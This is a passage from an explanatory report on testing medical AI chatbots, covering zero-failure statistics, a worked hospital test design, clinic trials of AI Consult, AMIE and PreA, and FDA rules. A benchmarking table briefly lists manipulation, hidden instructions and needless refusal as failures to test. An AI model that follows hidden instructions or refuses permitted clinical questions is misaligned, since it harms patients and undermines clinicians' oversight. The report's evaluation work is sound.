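If the labels catch half the harms ($s = 0.5$), the bound doubles to about 2.5%. If they all miss the same kind of harm, $s$ is zero for that kind and the result gives no bound on its rate. Evaluators have to measure $s$ separately, because they can't estimate it from a test that detected no harms.

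Harm is also hard to label. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) compared an automated judge with a clinical reference standard on decisions by medical AI systems. Agreement (kappa) was 0.54 on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable but only 0.21 on whether a decision was potentially unsafe. The human annotators also agreed with each other least about harm. The judge mostly erred by rating too many decisions unsafe (50.0%, compared with 23.5% in the reference standard). If the kappa and the two percentages describe the same set of decisions, they imply that the judge also missed more than a quarter of the unsafe ones.

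### Repeated answers and related questions

The rule of three assumes independent cases. An evaluator who asks 300 questions ten times each has 3,000 answers, but a system that gets a question right once will probably get it right again. If $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same question and $m$ is the number of answers per question, then $N$ answers are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

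independent ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 on a programming benchmark. If medical answers behave similarly, the 3,000 answers are worth between 314 and 475. With no harmful answers, the bound would be between 0.6% and 1%, far above the 0.1% that the raw count suggests.

Different versions of one case cause the same problem. In NOHARM, Wu and colleagues found correlations of 0.5 to 0.85 within a case. By the same formula, its 100 cases and their 1,000 variants provide as much information as 116 to 183 independent items. Wu and colleagues therefore resampled whole cases to calculate their intervals. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) derives standard errors for clustered questions like these.

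Questions about the same source document can also form a cluster. Suppose a test asks ten questions about each of 30 drug labels. If the system always gets all ten questions on a label right or all ten wrong, the test has 30 independent cases, and a perfect score shows only that the failure rate is below about 10%. When there are no failures, the data contain no information about how correlated failures on the same label are, so the cautious choice is to count labels instead of questions.

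This penalty does not apply when evaluators draw questions one at a time, at random, from everything patients ask. Even if several questions are about ibuprofen, each is a separate draw from the same population, so the rule of three holds for that population.

Asking a question repeatedly still helps identify which questions are dangerous. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 responses to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. A single response gave a different verdict from the majority on about 7.5% of prompts, and the paper recommends at least three responses per prompt. Rare harmful answers require more responses. If a system gives a harmful answer to a question one time in ten, a single try has a 10% chance of revealing it and ten tries have a 65% chance. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of an unsafe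 output with a probability of one in a million, which ten tries will almost certainly miss.

### Subgroups and several kinds of harm

The harm rate in a small group of patients may be much higher than the upper bound for all patients. Kan's test has 14 questions about pregnancy and 7 about breastfeeding. Even if clinicians had found every answer harmless, the upper bounds for these groups would have been 19% and 35%. These figures come from the exact equation because the rule of three is too rough for samples this small. To show a rate below 1% in a subgroup, evaluators need about 300 questions from that subgroup, however many they have from other patients.

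Suppose a test of 300 questions finds no overdoses, missed interactions, missed warnings, delayed care or needless referrals. Taken alone, each harm has a 95% upper bound of 1% on its rate. To be 95% confident that all five bounds hold at once, an evaluator has to divide the 5% error probability among them, which raises each bound to $-\ln(0.01)/300 = 1.5\%$. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops more refined methods for unseen categories.

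Adding up separate bounds is the opposite mistake. Five bounds of 1% add up to 5%, but the test found no harm of any kind in 300 answers, so the bound on the total harm rate is still 1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three results this way makes them more pessimistic than the 5% significance level implies.

### Trying again until the system passes

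A system with a true harm rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a zero-failure test with 300 questions. If the developer makes ten slightly different versions, none of them any safer, and tests each on 300 new questions, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. Reusing the same questions is worse, because the developer can fix the answers that failed without improving any others.

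Changing the limit after seeing the results has a similar effect. ISO says manufacturers should set their criteria for acceptable risk before they start the assessment, because the results could otherwise influence them. ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), the final draft of its machine-learning guidance, says the same about performance criteria and advises keeping training data separate from test data. Both are good advice for language models too. A buyer should also ask how many versions the developer tested, because a report of the successful one may not mention the others.

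### A worked design

Suppose a hospital wants to add a chatbot to its patient portal to answer questions about medicines. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that tools for patients may need stricter controls, because patients are less likely than clinicians to recognise errors. The numbers below are only one reasonable set of choices.

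The hospital first defines an answer as severely harmful if following it could lead to death, lasting injury or a hospital stay. An answer is moderately harmful if following it could make the patient need treatment, stop a drug they need or make an unnecessary emergency department visit. Omissions count in both categories, so "Ask your doctor" is a harmful answer for a woman who is 32 weeks pregnant and plans to take ibuprofen tonight, because it doesn't warn her against taking it.

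The hospital sets fixed limits for severe harm, 0.5% of answers overall and 1% for women who are pregnant or breastfeeding. The second limit is looser only because testing a stricter one would take more questions than the hospital can check. At 1,000 questions a day, a 0.5% rate would mean five severely harmful answers daily. A hospital that can't accept that needs a lower limit and a larger sample.

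The tool's rate of moderate and severe harm combined must be no more than two percentage points above that of the hospital's own pharmacists, who answer the same questions in writing with their usual resources. Severe harm alone is too rare for this comparison. If both rates were 0.2%, 2,000 questions would produce about four severely harmful answers from the tool and about four from the pharmacists.

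The hospital draws 2,000 questions at random from the past year's messages about medicines, and another 850 from women who were pregnant or breastfeeding. It keeps questions with missing information. The tool answers each question once, and the pharmacists answer the main 2,000. The evaluators add 100 answers with planted severe errors to measure how many the readers catch.

Two clinicians read each answer independently, without knowing who wrote it. If they disagree, a third reads it and the majority decides. Reading an answer took an average of 239 seconds in Bologna and colleagues' study. At that rate, reading all 4,950 answers twice would take about 660 hours, or 33 hours each for 20 clinicians, not counting third readings.

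The tool passes if it meets all of these conditions:

1. At most 3 of the 2,000 main answers are severely harmful.
2. At most 2 of the 850 answers for pregnant or breastfeeding women are severely harmful.
3. The 95% upper bound on the difference between the tool's overall harm rate and the pharmacists' is below two percentage points.
4. The developer has made no more than two attempts, each with new questions.

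Three severely harmful answers in 2,000 give an upper bound of 0.39%. If the readers catch 90 of the 100 planted errors, the corrected bound is 0.43%, and it stays below 0.5% if they catch at least 78. If they catch fewer than 85, the hospital should train them better and repeat the readings, because a result near 78 could be luck. Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the corrected bound is probably a little too low.

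The hospital doesn't need to adjust for testing several conditions, because the tool has to meet every one, but this requirement gives a good tool more ways to fail. Suppose the readers catch 90% of severe errors, and both the tool and the pharmacists give harmful answers to 5% of questions, but not the same ones. The standard error of the difference is then $\sqrt{0.095/2000}$, or 0.7 percentage points, and the tool has a 90% chance of meeting the third condition.

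| True rate of severe harm | Chance of meeting conditions 1 to 3 in one attempt |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 77% |
| 0.2% | about 37% |
| 0.5% | 2% at most |

The design is good at rejecting a tool at the 0.5% limit, even with two attempts. But it would also usually reject a tool with a rate of 0.2%, which is well within the limit. This is mainly because such a tool has only a 52% chance of meeting the first condition. Checking 5,000 of its answers and allowing up to 12 severe ones would raise that chance to 88% with the same upper bound, but would take about 400 more hours of reading.

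## What have studies in working clinics found?

Passing a test like this one shows that a tool's written answers are good enough, but not what a tired clinician will do with them or whether patients will get better. Finding that out requires live use, which researchers usually introduce in stages so that early mistakes reach few patients.

| Stage | What happens | What it can detect | Main weakness |
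|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow deployment | The system runs on live cases, but carers don't see its output | Missing data, slow replies, too many alerts | Nobody acts on the advice |
| Supervised early use | People use the system while someone checks it | Misread answers, advice that arrives too late | Few cases, and the supervisor alters the result |
| Before-and-after comparison | A clinic compares its results with earlier ones | Changes in prescribing, referrals or visit length | Other things change at the same time |
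| Randomised trial | Chance decides who gets the tool | Effects on patients, over-reliance, ignored warnings | Usually too small for rare harm |
| Continued monitoring | The clinic keeps tracking use after launch | New habits, effects of updates, rare harm | Often no comparison group |

*Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* describes early, supervised use of an AI tool by staff at four facilities in rural Kenya, covering 550 newborn cases. Experts judged 75% of its recommendations correct and another 15% partly correct; the remaining 10% were neither.

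Before-and-after comparisons are easy to make but hard to interpret. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, introduced rule-based reminders in 2019 and 2020. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year. Because Penda was making other improvements at the same time, and the 40% was a national figure rather than Penda's own, we can't tell how much of the rise came from the reminders.

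### Two studies of AI Consult

Penda's later tool, AI Consult, has had much stronger tests. It uses a language model to read a clinician's notes during a visit, then shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians can ignore a yellow alert but have to acknowledge a red one before they continue. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. AI Consult comments on notes without being asked a question, so it only partly resembles a reference tool.

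Early testing revealed problems that could not have been found by scoring answers against a key. When feedback arrived as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, the clinician had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Acknowledging one red alert could also trigger another.

Penda then gave AI Consult to about half of its clinicians, and Korom and colleagues compared visits to clinicians who had the tool with visits to those who didn't. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed with a randomised trial at 16 clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomised the 103 clinical officers instead of the patients, because what an officer learns from the tool with one patient can affect how they treat the next one without it.

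| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 39,849 | 9,347 in the main analysis |
| Physicians' ratings of the notes | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI | 74% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, 71% for the treatment plan |
| What happened to patients | 3.8% not feeling better with AI, 4.3% without | Treatment failed in 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without |
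| Significant difference for patients? | No | No |

In both studies, the physicians' ratings improved but the patients' results did not clearly change, possibly because the physicians were rating notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and in the trial they could copy its suggestions into the record. A fuller note can look like better care even if the clinician treated the patient the same way. The largest improvement in Korom and colleagues' study was a 32% fall in history-taking errors, which fits this explanation. Some behaviour did change in the trial, though, where spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the model cost to run.

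Most patients also recover whatever the clinician does. Judging from Korom and colleagues' figures, physicians found treatment errors in roughly 55% of visits without AI Consult, yet treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the later trial. Most of these errors must have had no detectable effect within two weeks. A drop in the errors physicians find is therefore weak evidence that fewer patients are harmed.

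GPT-4.1 also graded the visits in the first study. Its grades showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% from the physicians' grades.

In the trial, treatment failure meant a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing which group each patient was in. Two physicians independently judged each reported event, and a third decided when they disagreed.

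The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but after adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues found 23% lower odds of failure with it (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjustment can reverse the direction because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 585 patients without AI and 90 with it, while another contributed 24 without and 329 with. If AI lowered the failure rate from 4% to 3% at a clinic with sicker patients and from 1% to 0.8% elsewhere, the AI group could still have a higher overall rate if most of its patients came from the first clinic. The adjusted result is the better estimate, but it is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

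Penda and OpenAI employees wrote most of the 2025 paper. The trial was more independent, because the Gates Foundation paid for it and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis. However, OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool, and two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda.

### Rare harm and rare benefit

Agweyu and colleagues recorded 33 serious events (27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths), and reviewers linked none of them to AI Consult. They conclude in the abstract that the assistance "was safe", but warn in the discussion that the lack of a difference between the groups isn't evidence of equal safety. In the main analysis, 14 patients with AI and 17 without went to hospital or died. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the trial can't rule out that AI nearly doubled the odds of these events.

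A trial that could detect a modest difference would have to be enormous. For 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

patients, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the event rates in the two groups. The rate without AI was 0.365%. If AI cut it by a quarter, to 0.274%, the formula gives about 60,000 patients per group. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so Agweyu and colleagues multiplied their own sample size by 1.5. With the same adjustment, the total comes to about 180,000. Agweyu and colleagues also say it would take more than 100,000, and they decided not to extend the trial.

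*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off. Outcomes that researchers can clearly attribute to the tool, such as note quality, matter less to patients than outcomes such as death, which have many other causes.

Rare benefits are just as hard to measure. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her catch a heart defect in a baby she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. A few such cases could matter more than a small change in the treatment failure rate, but they would hardly affect that rate.

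### Ignored warnings and harmful advice

In the AI Consult trial, physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232.

The physicians considered 716 of these responses unjustified. Clinicians had ignored the advice completely in only 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the unjustified responses they had followed some or all of it. At most 82 of those involved neutral or unsafe advice. The main problem therefore seems to be that clinicians did only some of what a sound alert recommended, which a more accurate model wouldn't necessarily fix.

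Clinicians also follow bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), an earlier study from Agweyu's group, reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when Penda was using the first version of AI Consult. Physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. In another 118 visits, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that was absent from the final version. These counts don't show whether the tool did more good than harm, because the harms could have been worse than the risks it removed. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) adds that 46% of the harmful recommendations concerned inappropriate medication, and that a follow-up review found no patients harmed as a result.

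Penda's own team had audited 100 randomly chosen cases from the same version and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess. If the true rate had been 7.8%, the probability of that result would have been about 0.03%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The tool may have changed between the two reviews, or Penda's reviewers may have been more lenient. In either case, buyers have reason to ask for a review by people who didn't build the product.

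Researchers can study over-reliance more directly by deliberately giving doctors wrong answers, which they can't do when real patients are being treated. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) collected 736 paired decisions on skin conditions from 46 physicians, who didn't know that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The model made the physicians more accurate overall but also misled some of them. An average improvement can therefore hide mistakes that doctors would not have made alone.

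### AMIE with real patients

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) interviews patients by text chat and suggests possible diagnoses. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried it with 100 patients who had booked urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. A physician watched every chat live, ready to stop it if there was potential for clinical harm. The clinic then sent the transcript to the clinician who was due to see the patient.

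The supervisors never had to stop a chat. By the rule of three, the true rate of such stops could still be about 3%, and the rate of errors could be higher because supervisors corrected mistakes without stopping the chat. Supervisors stepped in with three patients. One had symptoms that might have meant an emergency, one needed clearer advice on when to seek emergency care, and AMIE had told the third that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

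The patients were a selected group. More than half of the clinic's 1,452 urgent visits during the study were by people over 60, but only 39% of the participants said they were 50 or older. Patients needed a computer rather than a phone, and the study excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health problems. Even so, during the chat, two people turned out to want help with a different problem from the one they had booked for, one related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. The researchers excluded both, but a public chatbot would have had to answer them.

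AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%. The researchers took the final diagnosis from the patients' records eight weeks later. For 52 of the 98 patients in the analysis, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so it rested largely on the judgement of a clinician who may have read AMIE's list. AMIE could therefore have influenced the answer used to score it. Its accuracy was somewhat higher for these patients, though the difference wasn't significant.

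Physicians also compared AMIE's treatment plans with the clinicians' plans. They found no significant difference in safety but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The raters weren't supposed to know who had written which plan, but the blinding was only partly successful. They made a guess in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were correct (59% of all cases).

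Google's parent company funded the study, and many of its authors work for Google. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the study's publication in October. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether relationships improved. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a trial with the company Included Health that could provide a comparison, but no results appear to be out yet.

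### A randomised trial in two Chinese hospitals

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and writes a referral report with possible diagnoses and tests. The trial assigned patients in western China to use PreA before seeing a specialist, use it with help from staff, or not use it. The analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists.

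Consultations lasted 3.1 minutes on average for patients who used PreA alone and 4.4 minutes for those who didn't use it. The patients who used PreA had already spent 3.5 minutes with the chatbot, so it saved time for doctors, not patients. Specialists rated PreA's reports 3.7 out of 5 for helping to coordinate care, compared with 1.7 for the control reports. But the control reports gave only the patient's age and sex, so almost any medical history would have been more useful.

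Tao and colleagues also checked whether doctors were copying PreA. They trained a classifier to tell the notes of doctors who had PreA's report from those of doctors who didn't, and it did little better than chance. They call this "compelling evidence" against direct adoption. The result makes widespread copying unlikely, but a classifier that detects general differences could easily miss a few wrong diagnoses that doctors had accepted from the chatbot.

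The trial's main results concern time and satisfaction, not health. A shorter consultation may be more efficient, or the doctor may have missed something. The team that ran the trial had also developed PreA. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports another randomised trial of a patient-facing chatbot, run by an overlapping team.

### What researchers have to disclose

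Four reporting standards tell researchers what to include in a paper. They overlap, but each suits a different kind of study.

| Standard | Kind of study | Right answers and raters | Sampling and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Development or testing of language models in healthcare | Who labelled the data, their experience, instructions and agreement, and details of any model that helped | Where the data came from and from what dates |
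| CHART (2025) | Chatbots that give health advice | What counted as a good answer and how evaluators graded it | How researchers chose the questions, the exact prompts and the date they asked them |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early live use | Errors, harms, and how often users departed from the advice | How researchers recruited patients and users, and any changes to the system |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials | How researchers assessed outcomes and analysed the system's errors | Who and what data qualified, which version they tested, and how people used its output |

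Following TRIPOD-LLM's items on raters would have answered most of the open questions about Kan's pharmacist audit, such as how many pharmacists took part and how often they disagreed. But reporting these details doesn't improve the reference standard, and a paper could meet the requirement by stating that one unqualified person graded the answers.

Brodeur and colleagues followed the TRIPOD-LLM reporting guidelines, and Agweyu and colleagues followed CONSORT-AI. Other studies follow such guidelines unevenly. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024) checked 65 randomised trials, mostly of older kinds of AI, and found that the typical trial reported 90% of the CONSORT-AI items. Many still left out the algorithm's version, which readers need in order to tell whether the results apply to the current product. Huo, Boyle and colleagues (2025) reviewed 137 early studies of chatbot health advice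 and found that only 54 gave the date when the researchers asked their questions.

Bedi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that only 5% of 519 evaluations of language models in healthcare used real patient data. Their review ends in February 2024, before any of the live studies described here, so the share may have risen since.

### Are trials too slow?

The AI Consult trial tested GPT-4o, which was long out of date when the results appeared in 2026. Agweyu and colleagues accept that their results describe one moment and don't show what newer models can do. Running a trial can seem pointless if developers replace their models every few months.

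But the trial itself was fast, enrolling patients for 86 days and following each for two weeks. The journal received the paper five months after enrolment ended and accepted it more than five months later. Researchers could therefore share trial results much sooner by publishing them before peer review.

Some findings also still apply when the model is replaced. Clinicians will probably keep following only part of a good alert, and reports will still arrive too late to read. In the AMIE study, clinicians said in 16 of 60 surveys that they hadn't had a chance to look at the chat before the appointment. Other findings may not hold for a new model. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians may start ignoring alerts if there are too many, so a model that raises more of them could be less useful even if it is more accurate.

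A model may be replaced even during a short study. After 50 chats, Brodeur and colleagues switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become too slow. They expected little loss of quality, but with no stops in 50 chats, the upper bound on the stop rate for either model alone is about 6%.

A platform trial is one way to keep up with AI updates. It runs under a single protocol while adding or dropping treatments, as Britain's RECOVERY trial did with drugs for COVID-19. A network of clinics could test each new version of an AI this way. When the developer released an update, a random half of the clinicians would get it first, while the others kept the old version for a few weeks.

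This could also make very large trials possible. The AI Consult trial enrolled about 113 patients a day, so reaching 180,000 would take more than four years. Penda has over 1,000 visits a day, so a trial that counted every visit would take about six months. Finding out what happened to all those patients would be difficult. Agweyu and colleagues relied on phone calls, and a clinic's own records may not show that a patient later went to hospital elsewhere.

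Continuous trials also have to account for clinicians changing as they use a tool. During Korom and colleagues' study, the share of AI-assisted visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, apparently because clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered it. Clinicians who have used an old version for a year aren't comparable with newcomers, so each comparison needs a fresh randomisation. If a network tests every update, some will look better by chance, just as a system can pass by chance if its developer keeps retesting it.

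Like the *SymptomAI* experiment, a comparison of two versions can't show whether either is better than no AI. To show that, a platform trial would have to withhold the tool from some clinicians, which may become difficult once their colleagues depend on it. The best time for a trial against usual care is therefore before the whole network adopts the tool. After that, randomising who gets each update first would cost little more than giving it to everyone at once.

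## What evidence does the United States regulator ask for?

A company can sell many medical question-answering systems in the United States without running any study of this kind or sending the FDA any evidence. The agency can demand evidence only if the product is a medical device. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, AI is legally a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The FDA usually does not regulate AI that handles scheduling or billing, or that gives general wellness information.

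Language models fit this definition badly. Companies that sell medical products usually don't build the foundation model, a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks. In a 2024 briefing for its advisers, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA wrote that foundation models are generally not devices themselves. It also warned that when a system can answer almost anything, the limits of its intended use become hard to confirm. Without a clear intended use, the agency struggles to decide the product's risk and which rules apply.

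### Software that advises clinicians

Some software with an obvious medical purpose is exempt too. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took software out of the device definition if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns from equipment that monitors the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
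3. It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the maker doesn't intend anyone to rely primarily on the software.

A chatbot for patients fails the third condition, no matter how good its sources are. Congress presumably assumed that patients are less able than doctors to spot bad advice.

Retrieval systems show their sources, which can help them meet the fourth condition if the linked pages support the answer. Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the pages cited by Google's AI Overviews, a consumer product, supported only 57% of the checkable statements. Clinicians also often use OpenEvidence outside their specialty, where sources are harder to judge. The condition concerns what the software makes possible, so a tool can meet it even if busy clinicians rarely open a source.

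In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exemption as excluding software that recommends one specific treatment instead of a list of options. In January 2026, it said it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The law hasn't changed, so the FDA could reverse this policy.

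"Don't take ibuprofen" is a single recommendation of this kind for a woman who is 32 weeks pregnant. In other cases, experts may not agree that only one option is appropriate. The two oncologists in *OpenMTB-Audit* disagreed in 16 of 50 cases about whether the evidence supported a drug. The maker first decides whether there is only one appropriate option, and the FDA may never review that decision.

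### Three products

| Product | Is it a device? | What the maker files before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot that gives general health information | Probably not, if the maker doesn't intend it for diagnosis or treatment | Nothing |
| Reference tool for clinicians | No, if it meets all four conditions | Nothing |
| Insulin-dosing adviser for patients | Yes | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually in a 510(k) or De Novo application |

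The consumer chatbot has the weakest case for avoiding FDA regulation. If its maker advertised it as a way to find out whether chest pain is a heart attack, the company could hardly deny intending it for diagnosis. It couldn't use the clinician exemption either. The FDA might choose not to enforce the rules for a low-risk function, but deciding who needs an ambulance is not low-risk.

The insulin adviser is much easier to classify, because choosing a dose is treatment and the advice goes to a patient. If the system also reads a continuous glucose monitor, it fails the first condition as well.

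In a 510(k) application, the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no such equivalent. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared a product from the company UpDoc that uses generative AI, the kind of AI that produces new text or images. The product was cleared through a 510(k), K253281, on 23 December 2025. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get such clearances. Some other reports state that no regulated device uses generative AI.

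The simplest explanation is that the "none" reports predate that clearance. They may also count only devices whose medical advice comes from a language model, which could exclude UpDoc's product. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, supervised by clinicians. The FDA's 2024 definition covers any device in which generative AI is integral to its output or functionality, and a product that works by conversation appears to meet it.

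The maker of an insulin adviser would have less to prove if a separate dosing rule, rather than a language model, chose the dose. The maker could test the rule like any other calculator, then check that the model passes it the right numbers and reports the result accurately.

The FDA can clear a device without evidence that it benefits patients. *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (epocrates, 2026) summarises a study of almost 1,400 FDA-authorised AI-enabled devices. Almost all had evidence only on accuracy or other substitutes for patients' health. Hundreds of thousands of clinicians use the exempt clinician tools, which don't have to file even that evidence.

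### How the FDA came to ask for advice

The FDA first consulted its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI on 20 and 21 November 2024. An FDA scientist, Dr. Badano, described three ways to evaluate these systems. According to the FDA's summary of the meeting, he warned that developers can fit their systems too closely to benchmark data, that expert evaluation is expensive and subjective, and that automated evaluation needs careful oversight. One danger was leakage between models, which presumably means that the judging model and the system it grades share information or flaws. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) classifies evaluation methods similarly and discusses how to balance rigour against practicality and scale.

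Committee members disagreed about the FDA's role. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory professionals, reports that some thought manufacturers or health systems should be accountable. Others asked whether the FDA should be involved at all, since it doesn't regulate the practice of medicine. Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo argued that local governance probably matters more than national governance because values differ from place to place.

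Members of the public, by contrast, mostly wanted stronger regulation. The FDA's summary of the public hearing records a call for clear notices to users of consumer health devices that use generative AI, and for prompt removal of unsafe products. The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices.

On 18 August 2026, the FDA next published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is not policy, guidance or draft guidance. The FDA says the paper doesn't set out the evidence it expects in future applications. The paper also doesn't settle whether the FDA already has the legal power to do what it describes. It contains no requirements that a company could comply with or that the FDA could use to reject a product.

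### The two axes of risk

The FDA proposes placing each function of a product on a grid. One axis is how independently the function acts, and the other is how bad the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output. The first has four levels:

- information that doesn't direct anyone to act, such as a cardiovascular risk score
- information that does, such as telling someone to seek emergency care
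- action under a clinician's supervision
- fully autonomous action

Innolitics lists several of the FDA's examples:

| | Milder consequences | More severe consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives advice** | Hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain; how to adjust long-acting insulin |
| **Acts alone** | Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Starting orders for clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke |

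A maker can't move its product lower on the grid by adding "talk to your doctor" to advice that otherwise tells the patient what to do. The FDA also considers where a long conversation is likely to lead, because a chat that begins with general information may end with a recommendation. Needless escalation counts as harm too.

The law firm WSGR explains that the same output may carry more risk when the user is a patient rather than a professional, or a generalist rather than a specialist. A measurement that comes with no instructions can also be risky, because the user may be unable to check it.

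Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid to ISO 14971, the risk standard that combines the probability of harm with its severity. As a device becomes more autonomous, fewer people check its output, so a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. This reasoning makes sense, but the FDA should be careful about how much it assumes supervision lowers the risk. At Penda Health, more than half of the recommendations that physicians identified as actively harmful ended up in the clinicians' final notes.

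The grid also omits some of what a maker most needs to know. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't explain which functions are devices, and doesn't match positions on the grid to the three existing device classes or to particular amounts of evidence.

### Benchmarking across ten elements

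No one can test a system on every question a patient might type, so the FDA suggests checking a set of competencies before launch, first on benchmarks and then under clinical conditions. This approach borrows from how medicine assesses doctors, who are not tested on every case they might meet.

It lists ten elements for benchmarking, and a maker would choose among them based on the product's intended use and risk. The last column of this table, which is not from the FDA, applies them to the ibuprofen question.

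| Element | What the FDA wants tested | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Too little and too much escalation, false reassurance | A woman at 33 weeks also mentions a severe headache and blurred vision |
| Staying within scope | Manipulation, hidden instructions, needless refusal | She insists that the system drop its warnings |
| Knowing its limits | False confidence, outdated information | The system repeats the old advice to avoid ibuprofen only in the last three months |
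| Clinical knowledge | Guidelines, interactions, special populations | It gives the 20-week limit |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions, conclusions drawn too early | It asks how far along she is |
| Working with numbers | Doses, units, impossible values | It works out the week from her due date |
| Communication | Health literacy, empathy, pressure on the user | It explains the risk in plain words |
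| Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording, long conversations | It gives the same advice when she rephrases the question |
| Performance in subgroups | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy | It understands her if she writes in dialect |
| Acting as an agent | Planning, tool errors, human checkpoints | It asks a clinician before changing her medication list |

The last element applies only to agentic systems, which plan and carry out several steps or use other software.

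This list covers several failures that ordinary accuracy tests miss. A multiple-choice examination, for instance, doesn't test whether a system asks for missing facts. The evaluator still has to decide how to combine the elements. A product that does well on nine elements but misses emergencies shouldn't pass just because its average score is high.

Lenz's more basic objection is that the FDA doesn't discuss how to write design requirements for a product whose answers vary. Makers normally write these requirements at the start and derive their pass marks from them, so she thinks the question of how to write them should come before any discussion of tests. She also notes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, which device makers already have to do.

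### Public benchmarks and independent graders

According to Innolitics, the FDA names three weaknesses in public benchmarks. The first is contamination, which happens when a model has seen the test questions during training. The second is saturation, which happens when top models score so highly that the test can't separate them, as with MedQA once Darwin had scored 100%. The third is that the questions may not represent real use.

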